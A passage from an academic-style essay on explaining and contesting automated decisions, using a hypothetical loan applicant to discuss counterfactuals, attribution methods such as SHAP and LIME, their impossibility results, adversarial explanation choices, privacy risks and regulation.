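| No missed payments | No, because she can't change the past | Not available as an action |
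| Both credit lines closed | Yes, probably within days | No, if she wasn't using them |
| Two more years at her address | Only by waiting, if her landlord lets her stay | Probably not, so it would only raise her score |

Only the extra income would both get her the loan and make her a safer borrower. Closing unused credit lines is the quickest route to approval, but it would raise her score without making her a safer borrower. If closing them meant paying off debts, it would also make her a safer borrower, because she would owe less each month. If the missed payment was her old bank's mistake, she can contest it and have the record corrected, which would bring her score to 6.

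Vredenburgh wants explanations to tell people what causes good outcomes, partly so that they work on those causes instead of substitutes for them. But knowing these causes isn't enough by itself. Building up savings would probably make Ana more likely to repay, but the lender's formula ignores savings, so she would still need to know the formula.

Ana can at least make up for a weakness in one input with a strength in another. Many rules for public benefits don't allow this. Under the US rules for public housing, a family is ineligible if its assets exceed $100,000 or if it owns a suitable home. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a test case in which both conditions applied to a family, and a language model correctly told the family that its assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

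Arunkumar V wrote executable versions of seven sets of rules, covering access to computer systems and eligibility for US benefits. In six of them, when several reasons for refusal applied, fixing only one was almost never enough. Twenty language models then explained refusals under these rules. Among 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% cited nothing that the person could change to get approved. The best commercial models gave usable reasons for 92% to 99% of refusals with more than one cause. Checking whether the stated reasons were true didn't show which explanations would work. An organisation therefore has to test the advice by making the suggested changes to a copy of the application and running the rules again.

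### What a challenger has to know

Under Huang and Grote's definition of contestability, a person needs enough information to demand that somebody revoke a decision. What counts as enough depends on whether the fault is in the data, the rule or the purpose.

To find a fault in the data, Ana has to see what the lender recorded about her and where it came from. Counterfactuals are a poor substitute. The lender could truthfully tell her either that having no missed payments would have been enough or that €10,000 more income would have been enough, and only the first would alert her to her old bank's mistake. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and propose letting people test a limited number of their own. Ana could enter zero missed payments and learn that a correction would get her the loan, but she would first need to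 suspect that the payment record was wrong. If the lender showed her scores as well as decisions, she could also catch a reversed address term, because adding a year at her address would lower her score.

To challenge a fault in the rule, she needs to know the rule and the lender's reasons for it. Sometimes a general description of the method is enough. An Australian government system estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, then sent debt notices to people who seemed to have received too much. The averaging overestimated seasonal workers' income in the months when they had no job. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case.

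A fault in the purpose is harder to see, because the data and the arithmetic may both be right. A hospital might want to know which patients need the most care but use a model that predicts which will cost the most. Patients who get little treatment because they have poor access to doctors would look healthy. To object, a patient has to know what the model predicts and why the hospital considers that a good measure of need. Huang and Grote treat questions about the whole model as a matter of justification, which developers and organisations should have to provide. That seems fair, since patients shouldn't have to run a statistical study before they complain.

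In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI how explanation and contestation fit together. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, then discussed a French welfare-fraud detection system from the viewpoints of the agency and a person the system had flagged. They also explored a map of the research literature. Most put the explanation cards in one group but split the contestation cards into several, including appeals, corrections, court cases and audits.

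Participants thought contestation depended more on what the researchers call normative explanations, which justify a system's use, than on descriptions of how the system works. They also thought contestation would achieve little if an agency had designed its system to punish people, aimed it disproportionately at vulnerable groups, or hidden the ways to complain without going to court. One worried that an agency that handled challenges properly would be overwhelmed by them. These are informed opinions from people the researchers found partly through their own contacts, and the study didn't test whether either kind of explanation helps anyone win an appeal.

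In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) studied what operators would do with an explanation. They showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock-up of a system that recommended drug doses or computer science courses, and asked them to think aloud. From the interviews, they catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions. Information about how to get help or report a problem led to the most actions outside the system, such as contacting someone. Participants also wanted to know how soon anything would happen. One teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system, because students need their places now.

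Of the "actions" the researchers counted, 2,190 were mental, such as understanding the model or trusting it more, compared with 270 in the outside world and 200 within the system. Understanding is valuable, but by this measure an explanation could count as actionable even if nobody did anything. The participants were also imagining what they would do, and none was the patient or student affected. The study's most useful lesson for Ana's lender is probably that a refusal letter should say where to send a correction and when to expect a reply.

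### Changing the rule together

An individual can rarely show that a rule is unfair to a group. US regulators, for example, treat it as a warning sign of discrimination if an employer hires one group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A single rejected applicant cannot compare these rates, so somebody has to combine many people's results. Vredenburgh suggests that free experts could do this too.

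*Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) describes how workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, responded when the company replaced a pay formula they understood with one they couldn't see. The workers investigated the change themselves by sending screenshots of their pay histories to a tool called the Shipt Calculator, which combined them and showed the workers how their pay had changed. This gave them evidence of the new formula's effects that they could use in bargaining, though it didn't reveal the formula itself.

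Some of the experts in Schmude and colleagues' study thought individual challenges had less potential to change a system than collective ones such as class actions. The Australian debt scheme shows that both kinds of challenge can reinforce each other. In 2019 the government conceded, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that it had no lawful basis for the debt it had calculated by averaging her income. The following year it announced refunds for about 470,000 debts.

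### How often people appeal, and how often they win

The best figures come from ordinary appeals rather than from rights specific to AI. Private Medicare plans in the US often require approval before they pay for treatment. In 2023 insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests, according to a 2025 report by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of those refusals, but 81.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded. People presumably appeal their strongest cases and often add missing documents, so the refusals that nobody appealed were probably more often right. Still, if appeals would have overturned only a quarter of them, that would be about 700,000 refusals in one year.

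Credit records are closer to Ana's problem. In a 2012 study for the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found and disputed a potentially important error, and about four in five of them got at least one change to a report. Credit scores also changed for 13% of all participants. This counts against Karlan and Kugelberg's view that the cases are too rare to matter, at least for credit. But these people benefited from seeing their own data and having expert guidance, and an explanation of the scoring model would not have replaced either.

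### Responses that change nothing

People who have a right to respond to a decision may still be unable to change it. In Arunkumar V's versions of three American benefit schemes, applicants could do nothing to reverse between 45% and 86% of refusals with several causes. These are shares of all possible combinations of circumstances, not of real applicants, so the figures for real applicants may be very different. An agency should tell people plainly when nothing they do will make them eligible, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

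Controls can also be fake. Adenuga and Dodge use "illusory agency" to describe controls that respond to people without affecting the underlying system, such as the close-door buttons in lifts. They cite an experiment in which social media users felt more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They would allow illusory controls only in low-stakes settings and alongside controls that do work. If Ana's lender offered an appeal form that nobody read, applicants would likewise report more satisfaction in surveys.

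Other appeals reach a person who can't help. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that blamed a "failure to cooperate". Vredenburgh quotes a state senator who said they could no longer call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. European law formally gives people more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when the GDPR permits a fully automated decision with serious effects, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. But if the lender's reviewer may only run the same formula on the same data, Ana will get the same score. Delay can make even a successful challenge useless, as CK's years in court over a €10 phone contract show.

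Few appeals may succeed because the original decisions were right, so a low success rate doesn't prove that an appeals process is a sham. An overseer can test the process by submitting appeals in which the right answer is known. For example, a test loan application could contain a missed payment that never happened, with a letter from the bank to prove it. The reviewer should be able to correct the record and get a new decision while the applicant still needs the loan. Another application could contain accurate data but involve a circumstance the formula ignores, such as large savings. The reviewer then needs the authority to depart from the score, or at least to send the objection to whoever can change the formula.

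## Whether one explanation can meet several requirements

Ana's lender would save work if it could write one explanation for its engineers, its loan officers, the regulator and Ana. That may be impossible even if everyone involved is honest and wants the others to succeed.

Ana's attributions and the advice to close both her credit lines are equally faithful, but the attributions give most of the weight to a missed payment she can't undo and none to the credit lines. Whether a change gets her the loan depends on the cut-off and on what she can change, and the attributions depend on neither. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 5 to 3, it would approve her, but her attributions would stay the same.

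The same gap appears in real lending data. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on three public datasets. For each refused applicant, they listed the four inputs with the largest scores from SHAP or LIME, much as an American lender might in a refusal notice. They then checked whether changing any one of the four would have led to approval. These are the results for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs like the rule at Ana's lender:

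| Dataset | Refused applicants who could succeed by changing one input | SHAP list included such an input | LIME list included such an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

Some of the failures aren't caused by the methods. In the HELOC data, 36.8% of refused applicants had to change at least two inputs to be approved and 22.2% could do nothing, so no list could have given them a single input that was enough to change. But SHAP also missed almost half of the people it could have helped. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change, such as age, raised the share of refused applicants it helped only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

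### Direction and continuity

The lender might look for an attribution method whose numbers always point towards a change that would get the applicant approved. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, any such method must be unstable, so that a very small change in the applicant's data can abruptly change the explanation.

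They treat an attribution φ(x) as a direction in which a person with data x could move, raising inputs with positive numbers and lowering those with negative ones. Let δ be the furthest the person can move, and let T(x) be the set of points within reach that give the result they want. A method is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever T(x) contains at least one point,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some y in T(x) and some α > 0.

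The first property requires the attribution to point directly at a change that works. This requirement is lenient, because any workable direction will do and the size of the numbers doesn't matter. If T(x) is empty, φ(x) can be anything. The second property is continuity: φ(x) never jumps when x changes by a tiny amount. The theorem states that, under mild conditions, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

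The paper's running example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. In the example, a website accepts a profile photo only if the person stands out from the background. If x is how much lighter the person is than the background, the website accepts the photo when x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. Editing can change x by up to 1.1.

At x = −0.5, the user can reach −1 but not 1. T(−0.5) is the interval from −1.6 to −1, so the attribution must be negative. By symmetry, it must be positive at x = 0.5. Between these two points, the nearer edge is at most 1 away, so the user can always get the photo accepted and T(x) is never empty. The website rejects the unchanged photo, so T(x) never contains x. This means that neither y − x nor the attribution can be zero. But a continuous function that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 must equal zero somewhere in between,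 so no continuous attribution can meet the requirement.

The example fits the paper's definitions if the model is the continuous function f(x) = x² − 1 and the user wants f(x) to be at least 0. Existing methods fail on it in different ways. SmoothGrad averages the model's slope around a point, which gives 2x here, while a counterfactual method searches for the nearest accepted photo.

| x | Can reach −1? | Can reach 1? | SmoothGrad | Nearest change that works |
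|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Yes | No | −1 | −0.5 |
| −0.05 | Yes | Yes | −0.1 | −0.95 |
| 0 | Yes | Yes | 0 | −1 or +1 |
| 0.05 | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | No | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |

SmoothGrad's explanation varies smoothly, but it gives no direction to a user at x = 0, even though they could fix the photo in two ways. Recommending the nearest change always works, but the recommended change jumps from almost −1 to almost +1 as x passes 0.

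The conflict arises when the reach is at least 1 but less than 2. With a shorter reach, the user at 0 can't get the photo accepted, so the attribution can pass through zero there. With a reach of 2 or more, every rejected user can succeed by making the person darker, so they can all get the same advice.

An applicant needs a direction that works for their own file, while an auditor with many files wants to check a few explanations and assume that similar people get similar ones. If two loan applicants differ by a few euros and receive opposite advice, the auditor will reasonably suspect an error or unequal treatment. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first when that is the purpose of the explanation. They also warn against dismissing the jumps as rare. The photo example has only one jump, but everyone near it has a close neighbour who gets the opposite advice.

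Ana's lender could avoid this conflict. Its rule adds up weighted inputs, so any mixture of two approved applications would also score at least 5. Fokkema and colleagues prove that when the accepted region has this property, and people can change their inputs freely, the nearest change both works and varies continuously. More complicated credit models can easily lack this property. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit and could get approved by cutting this to 66% or 50%, but not to 55%.

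### When attributions do no better than guessing

Attributions can't always give directions, and for a large class of methods they can also fail to show even roughly how a model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some comparison data, called the baseline. It is linear if, when the model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Ana's attributions have both properties, and so do those from SHAP and from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along the path from a baseline to the input.

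Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a small increase in an applicant's income would raise or lower the score, and sees only the attributions. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the analyst is asking about.
2. The possible models are varied enough that any behaviour within that range can occur together with many simple behaviours outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

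Let the analyst's sensitivity be the chance of a correct answer for the worst-case model in which the score falls, and specificity the same for models in which it rises. Then, however the analyst uses the attributions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1 without any attributions.

The proof works by changing the model outside the range, which alters the attribution but not the behaviour the analyst cares about. Imagine two models whose only input is income. Both give a score of 3 at €30,000 and at €40,000, the average income. In between, the first model's score rises to 3.5 at €35,000 and comes back down, while the second's falls to 2.5 and comes back up. An applicant on €30,000 gets an attribution of 3 − 3 = 0 from both models, but a small pay rise would help under the first and hurt under the second. Changing either model's score at €40,000 could give it any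 attribution.

A zero attribution therefore doesn't show that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for concluding that eligibility rules with SHAP values close to zero had no effect. The inference can fail even for the rule at Ana's lender. An engineer who knows that the rule adds up weighted inputs can recover each weight by dividing the input's attribution by Ana's difference from the average. The weight is −2 ÷ −1 = 2 for income and −3 ÷ 1 = −3 for missed payments. For the credit lines, the division is 0 ÷ 0, so the engineer can't recover the weight of the input that matters most to Ana.

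The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might do better on models produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that depend only on the model's behavior near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

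In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the problem to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone doesn't. If the model might be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative, even when the provider is honest and computes them exactly. Any finite number of such explanations is also uninformative, because a complicated enough model can satisfy all of them and still make any predictions on the other cases.

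This standard is strict because it counts only what someone can rule out with certainty. An "uninformative" counterfactual may still be all an applicant needs. If a lender truthfully tells someone that €34,000 would have been enough, they can aim for exactly that, though they can't assume that €35,000 would also work.

### How often methods disagree

If the lender computes attributions with several methods, it will often get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed, for example about which inputs were most important, their order, or whether an input counted for or against someone.

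The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network trained on data about defendants scored by COMPAS, the program in Loomis's case. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on the German Credit data, which have 20 inputs instead of 7, and worse still on news articles. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad hardly agreed at all about individual pixels (0.001).

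Explanation methods can largely agree on which inputs are important but rank them differently. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 inputs overall, but home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. On the German Credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only 6 of its top 10 inputs with SHAP methods. A lender that can list only four reasons might therefore send quite different notices depending on which method it uses.

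Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that methods compute different quantities because they differ in what they compare a case with and what they count as removing an input. Ana's credit lines went from 0 to −2 when the comparison changed, and both figures were right. *GRANITE* (2026) traces other disagreements to interactions and to inputs that vary together, and searches for groups of cases in which methods agree. But people who use these methods rarely have a principled way to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and researchers, in 86% of responses the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Lenders need a better reason than that for their choice,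 even if they are honest, and a dishonest one could pick whichever explanation suits it.

Even a single method can give conflicting answers. Income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so two equally good models may rely on them to different degrees, and the method may rank them in opposite orders. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when inputs overlap in this way, no ranking can be true to each model, stay the same when the lender retrains, and put every input in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

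### Ways out

These results limit what particular kinds of explanation can do, but they don't show that the lender must choose between satisfying a regulator and helping Ana. The two goals may be compatible.

The simplest solution is to give more than one explanation. The lender could send the regulator attributions and Ana a counterfactual, and neither would make the other less accurate. This takes more work, and someone who sees both may think they contradict each other, so the lender has to make clear which question each one answers. The explanations also need to be of different kinds, since Günther and colleagues show that more explanations of the same kind may add nothing. Choosing the right set for a real system is a separate design problem.

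Averaging is less promising. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. That would suit an engineer who wants to know which inputs models of this type tend to use. But only one of those models was used to refuse the applicant, and European law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the average could be the wrong explanation for an individual decision.

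Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of options instead of one direction. The website could tell the user at −0.5 to make the person darker, the user at 0.5 to make the person lighter, and anyone between −0.1 and 0.1 that either would work. The options still change suddenly at −0.1 and 0.1, but any two users within 0.2 of each other share at least one. The explanation is longer, though, and the user has to choose. For a loan with dozens of inputs, a full list of workable combinations could be too long to read.

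They also suggest describing the inputs in more abstract terms. The website could tell everyone to increase the contrast, which is correct for every rejected photo and never changes abruptly. But users would then have to work out whether to lighten or darken the person.

Another option is to restrict the model. If a decision tree's depth is limited and the recipient knows about the limit, SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals become informative by Günther and colleagues' definition. However, the lender may lose some accuracy, and attributions from a simple model still aren't advice. The models in the table of lending results were simple, yet SHAP still didn't identify a useful input for many people who had one.

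A different method of explanation can help even if the model stays the same. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative even for very complicated models, because it shows that nobody closer to the applicant gets a different decision. Most programs return the best counterfactual they can find, without that guarantee. Counterfactuals also have theoretical limits. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies several combinations of desirable properties that no method can have.

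Finally, someone with access to the model can test it directly instead of using attributions, by changing the inputs and running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. One of their examples tests whether changing some inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs are enough to detect this at least 90% of the time for a single input, with no false alarms. Ten inputs varied together need about 20,000 runs. That may take little compute for a small credit model but a lot for a large one, and each new question needs new runs.

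Cheon and colleagues use direct queries to calculate a "responsiveness score", the share of possible changes to one input that would lead to approval. If Ana needs the loan within three months and can't earn more by then, her credit lines score 50%, because closing one wouldn't get her approved but closing both would. Every other input scores zero. Unlike her attributions, these scores show her which input she can change to get approved.

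But a notice based only on them would leave out Ana's missed payment, because she can't undo it. In the HELOC data, 59% of refused applicants would get no reasons, which American law doesn't allow. And if the missed payment was her old bank's mistake, Ana wouldn't have the information she needed to contest the refusal.

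## When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

So far, Ana's lender has been trying to explain its decisions well. Suppose instead that it would prefer her not to challenge the refusal. It could discourage her without lying, by sending whichever of several accurate explanations gives her the least to argue with.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial settings, where their interests conflict. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting, since a misleading explanation would only waste their time. A bank explaining why it refused a loan is in an adversarial setting. It expects that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive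 to tell her anything that would help. Repeated dealings can keep people honest, because someone who gives bad explanations loses trust, but an applicant may ask a lender for only one explanation.

The criticism is aimed at post-hoc explanations, in which a separate program such as SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual program explains a single decision after a complex model has made it. Many machine-learning papers on these methods assume a cooperative setting, while legal discussions of explanation mostly concern adversarial ones.

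### Accurate but convenient

Bordt and colleagues describe four choices that let a provider influence an explanation without falsifying anything. One is the choice of method, because attribution methods often disagree. Even a single counterfactual method can produce many explanations. On the German Credit data, the researchers found more than 100 for each person. Ana's lender could avoid a dispute about her missed payment by telling her only about the €10,000 of extra income.

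The provider also sets the method's parameters. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near the applicant's data, and the provider decides how near. A counterfactual program needs a definition of closeness, and under one plausible definition, Ana's easiest option was to wait two years. Researchers can rule out plainly unreasonable settings, but many defensible ones remain.

Equally accurate models can draw the decision boundary, the line that separates approvals from refusals, in different places. On data about diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions, but their attributions could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A lender with several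 equally accurate models could therefore adopt the one whose explanations cause it the least trouble, and nobody could object that it was less accurate than the others.

The last choice is the reference data, meaning the group a method compares the applicant with. Suppose campaigners have accused Ana's lender of penalising renters, who move more often than homeowners. The lender could switch to comparing her with the average renter instead of the average applicant. The average renter earns €40,000, has missed no payments, has one credit line and has been at the same address for two years, so their score is 8 − 0 − 1 + 2 = 9.

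| Input | Ana | Average applicant | Attribution | Average renter | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 | −2 | €40,000 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Open credit lines | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Years at address | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Both sets of attributions are correct and add up to −6, but in the new set, the input that the campaigners complained about has a share of zero. The lender could even present the change as a courtesy to Ana, since the new set compares her with people in a similar position.

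These small experiments on public datasets show that providers have room to choose, but not how often companies use it. One result should still worry anyone who relies on explanations to judge a system. Researchers trained one model properly to classify breast tumours and another on random labels. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, yet their SHAP attributions were hard to tell apart.

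To check that the explanations are related to the decisions, an outside examiner would need to submit applications and see the results. But an examiner who can do that can also test the decisions directly. At Ana's lender, they could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the years at an address. Longer residence would turn some refusals into approvals, whichever reference group the lender uses in its letters. Access to the source code and training data would help the examiner confirm that the lender ran its explanation program properly, but there would still be no single correct explanation to compare the results with. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with access should ignore the provider's explanations and run their own tests.

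### Who pays for disclosure

A lender may also have respectable reasons for saying less. Explanations have costs, and these don't all fall on the company.

Applicants who know a rule can game it, raising their scores without becoming better borrowers, as Ana would by closing credit lines she never used. She would get a loan, but the lender would be less able to predict who will repay. Applicants who didn't know the trick might also lose out if the lender responded by raising its cut-off. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment on gaming in Kenya, where lenders' apps score people by how they use their phones. The researchers gave 1,557 people a similar app that used their phone behaviour to decide on cash payments. Rules that took into account how easily people could change each behaviour did better than standard ones. So a lender can partly deal with gaming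 by giving less weight to inputs that are easy to change, instead of keeping them secret. Some inputs, such as a record of missed payments, can't be gamed without dishonesty.

Explanations can also leak personal data about people who didn't ask for them. Models often behave slightly differently on the cases in their training data, so an explanation can hint at whether somebody's record was included. That would be sensitive if, for example, all the records came from patients with the same disease. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that attributions could reveal whether a record was in the training data for datasets on shopping and hospital stays with hundreds or thousands of inputs. On two datasets with far fewer inputs, their attacks did no better than guessing. They also found that people from minorities were at high risk when the explanations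 were influential training examples, because unusual records tend to have more influence.

Counterfactual explanations give loan applicants advice, but they can also help an attacker work out whose data trained the model, which puts past borrowers at risk. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) tested this on home-equity credit data. The most successful attack identified 5.1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who weren't in it. Guessing with the same error rate would have identified 1%. If an attacker started with equal numbers from both groups, about 84% of the people flagged would be in the training data. On income and diabetes data, the results were close to chance.

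Ana's explanation is also sensitive. Anyone who knew the lender's rule and reference group could work out her income and missed payments from her attributions, so the lender should protect the attributions as carefully as her application.

There are defences. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect what a program releases, with a smaller ε meaning a stricter limit. If a counterfactual method has this property, *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* shows that

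attacker's balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + (1 − e^(−ε)) / 2

where balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's success rates on people inside and outside the training data. Guessing scores 50%. The limit is about 55% when ε is 0.1 and 82% when ε is 1. But strict privacy can make the model less accurate and the advice harder to follow, so future applicants pay for protecting past ones. Newer methods may be cheaper. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and report that the defences in *DeepLeak* (2026) cut leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while making explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. They also conclude that no defence works equally well everywhere.

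A rival can use explanations to copy a model. In an experiment by Milli and co-authors, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, a copy of a model that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned detailed explanations, compared with 1,000 queries without explanations. Ordinary counterfactuals can also help a rival. On income data, a copy trained with 1,000 queries gave the same answers as the original about 93% of the time, and later researchers recovered some decision trees exactly. Limiting the number of queries therefore protects a company less than it used to. The company that paid for the model loses when a rival copies it, though borrowers may benefit from the extra competition. Applicants could also pool their letters to reconstruct a rule and check whether it is fair, much as the Shipt workers pooled their pay records.

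A company can lose trade secrets even if nobody copies its model. For instance, an explanation might reveal that an unusual kind of data predicts repayment well, and competitors would gain from the company's research without paying for it. This loss is harder to measure, and Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, knew of no research showing that explanations had caused any firm to lose intangible assets in practice. The copying experiments show that it could happen, but a company can disclose its secrets to a court or regulator in confidence, as EU law already expects. It may not have to disclose much. In a simulation with American credit data, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, found that a regulator could almost eliminate a racial gap in approvals using a summary of a lender's model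 based on five of its 518 inputs.

### A regulator that chooses the explanation

That simulation tests a theory in which a lender wants accurate predictions of repayment, while a regulator also wants, for example, similar approval rates across racial groups. The regulator can't take in the whole model, only a summary that adds up a few weighted inputs. The regulator can either restrict the lender to models as simple as the summary, or allow any model whose summary has the weights it has set.

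Let f be the predictions the lender would choose and g the predictions the regulator would prefer. Let the "error" of a summary be the average squared difference between a set of predictions and the closest weighted sum of the chosen inputs. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should allow complex models if

error in summarising (f − g) < error in summarising g.

Allowing a complex model is better for the regulator only if the disagreement is easier to summarise than the regulator's own ideal model. With a simple model, the regulator loses everything in its ideal that the summary can't express, whereas with a complex one it loses only the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The best summary therefore uses the inputs that best predict the disagreement, even if other inputs matter more to the model overall. If the two sides care about different groups of applicants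 but agree on each person's chance of repaying, a flexible model can suit both and the conflict disappears.

The data covered about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. The simulated lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. A "general" summary used the five inputs that best predicted repayment, and a "targeted" one used the five that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority.

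| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary | About 0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.114 |

The complex models with a summary had smaller gaps and made better predictions than the simple ones. This partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because the recipient now chooses what the explanation covers. In the renters' dispute, a regulator would ask for the weight on years at an address, and the lender couldn't make it disappear by changing the reference group.

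But the result depends on generous assumptions: the regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does, the summary is always correct, and the lender cares only about accuracy. Such a lender has no reason to undermine the regulator's aims once it has satisfied the regulator. A lender that wanted to discriminate could look for a way to do so using the other 513 inputs. Blattner and colleagues give a similar example from hiring. If a company can see only how an algorithm uses degrees, the manager who built it is free to decide how much weight to give gaps in a CV, which may be more common among one sex.

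### When a mandate can harm customers

Mohammadi and colleagues ask a different question, which is how required explanations affect competition. In their model, two firms compete on quality, price and explanations. What a customer gains from a firm is

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

where V is the basic value of the product, q its quality, θ how much the customer cares about quality, and p the price. The last term is the customer's dissatisfaction with the explanation. It grows with d, the distance between the firm's way of explaining and the one that would suit the customer, and with t, how much such a mismatch matters. The explanation level ξ runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

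A mandate for full explanations can leave everyone worse off, including the customers it was meant to help. If a regulator sets ξ to 1, the last term is zero for everybody. The firms' explanations no longer suit different customers, so the firms have to compete harder on price. Under some conditions, both firms would lose money and leave the market, and customers would have nothing to buy. Under others, when the firms explain in the same way, the market has no stable outcome.

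The paper's title could mislead, because the paper also finds that society generally does at least as well with mandatory explanations as with optional ones, provided the regulator picks the right level. The harm comes when the regulator requires too much explanation. The paper also assumes that explanations cost nothing, don't reduce accuracy, and don't help anyone game or copy the model. These three assumptions favour disclosure, so relaxing them would probably strengthen the case against full explanations.

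But the model also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, so it doesn't cover people who are refused, like Ana. It treats an explanation as something customers enjoy having, like better quality, and leaves out its use in correcting a record or exposing discrimination. The result is theoretical, with no data from real markets. It gives regulators a reason not to demand every possible detail, but offers little help in deciding what a lender owes the people it turns away.

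### Taking the choice away from the provider

Independent access is the strongest protection against explanations that suit the provider, since an examiner who can run the system doesn't depend on what the provider decides to say. But the examiner has to know what to look for, and may miss a problem that an explanation would have suggested. The provider could also connect the examiner to a better-behaved version of the system, so the examiner should check that it reproduces real past decisions. Access makes the system easier to copy, which is a reason to limit it to examiners bound by confidentiality. And even if an examiner found nothing wrong with the lender's rule, Ana would still need her own explanation of why the lender refused her.

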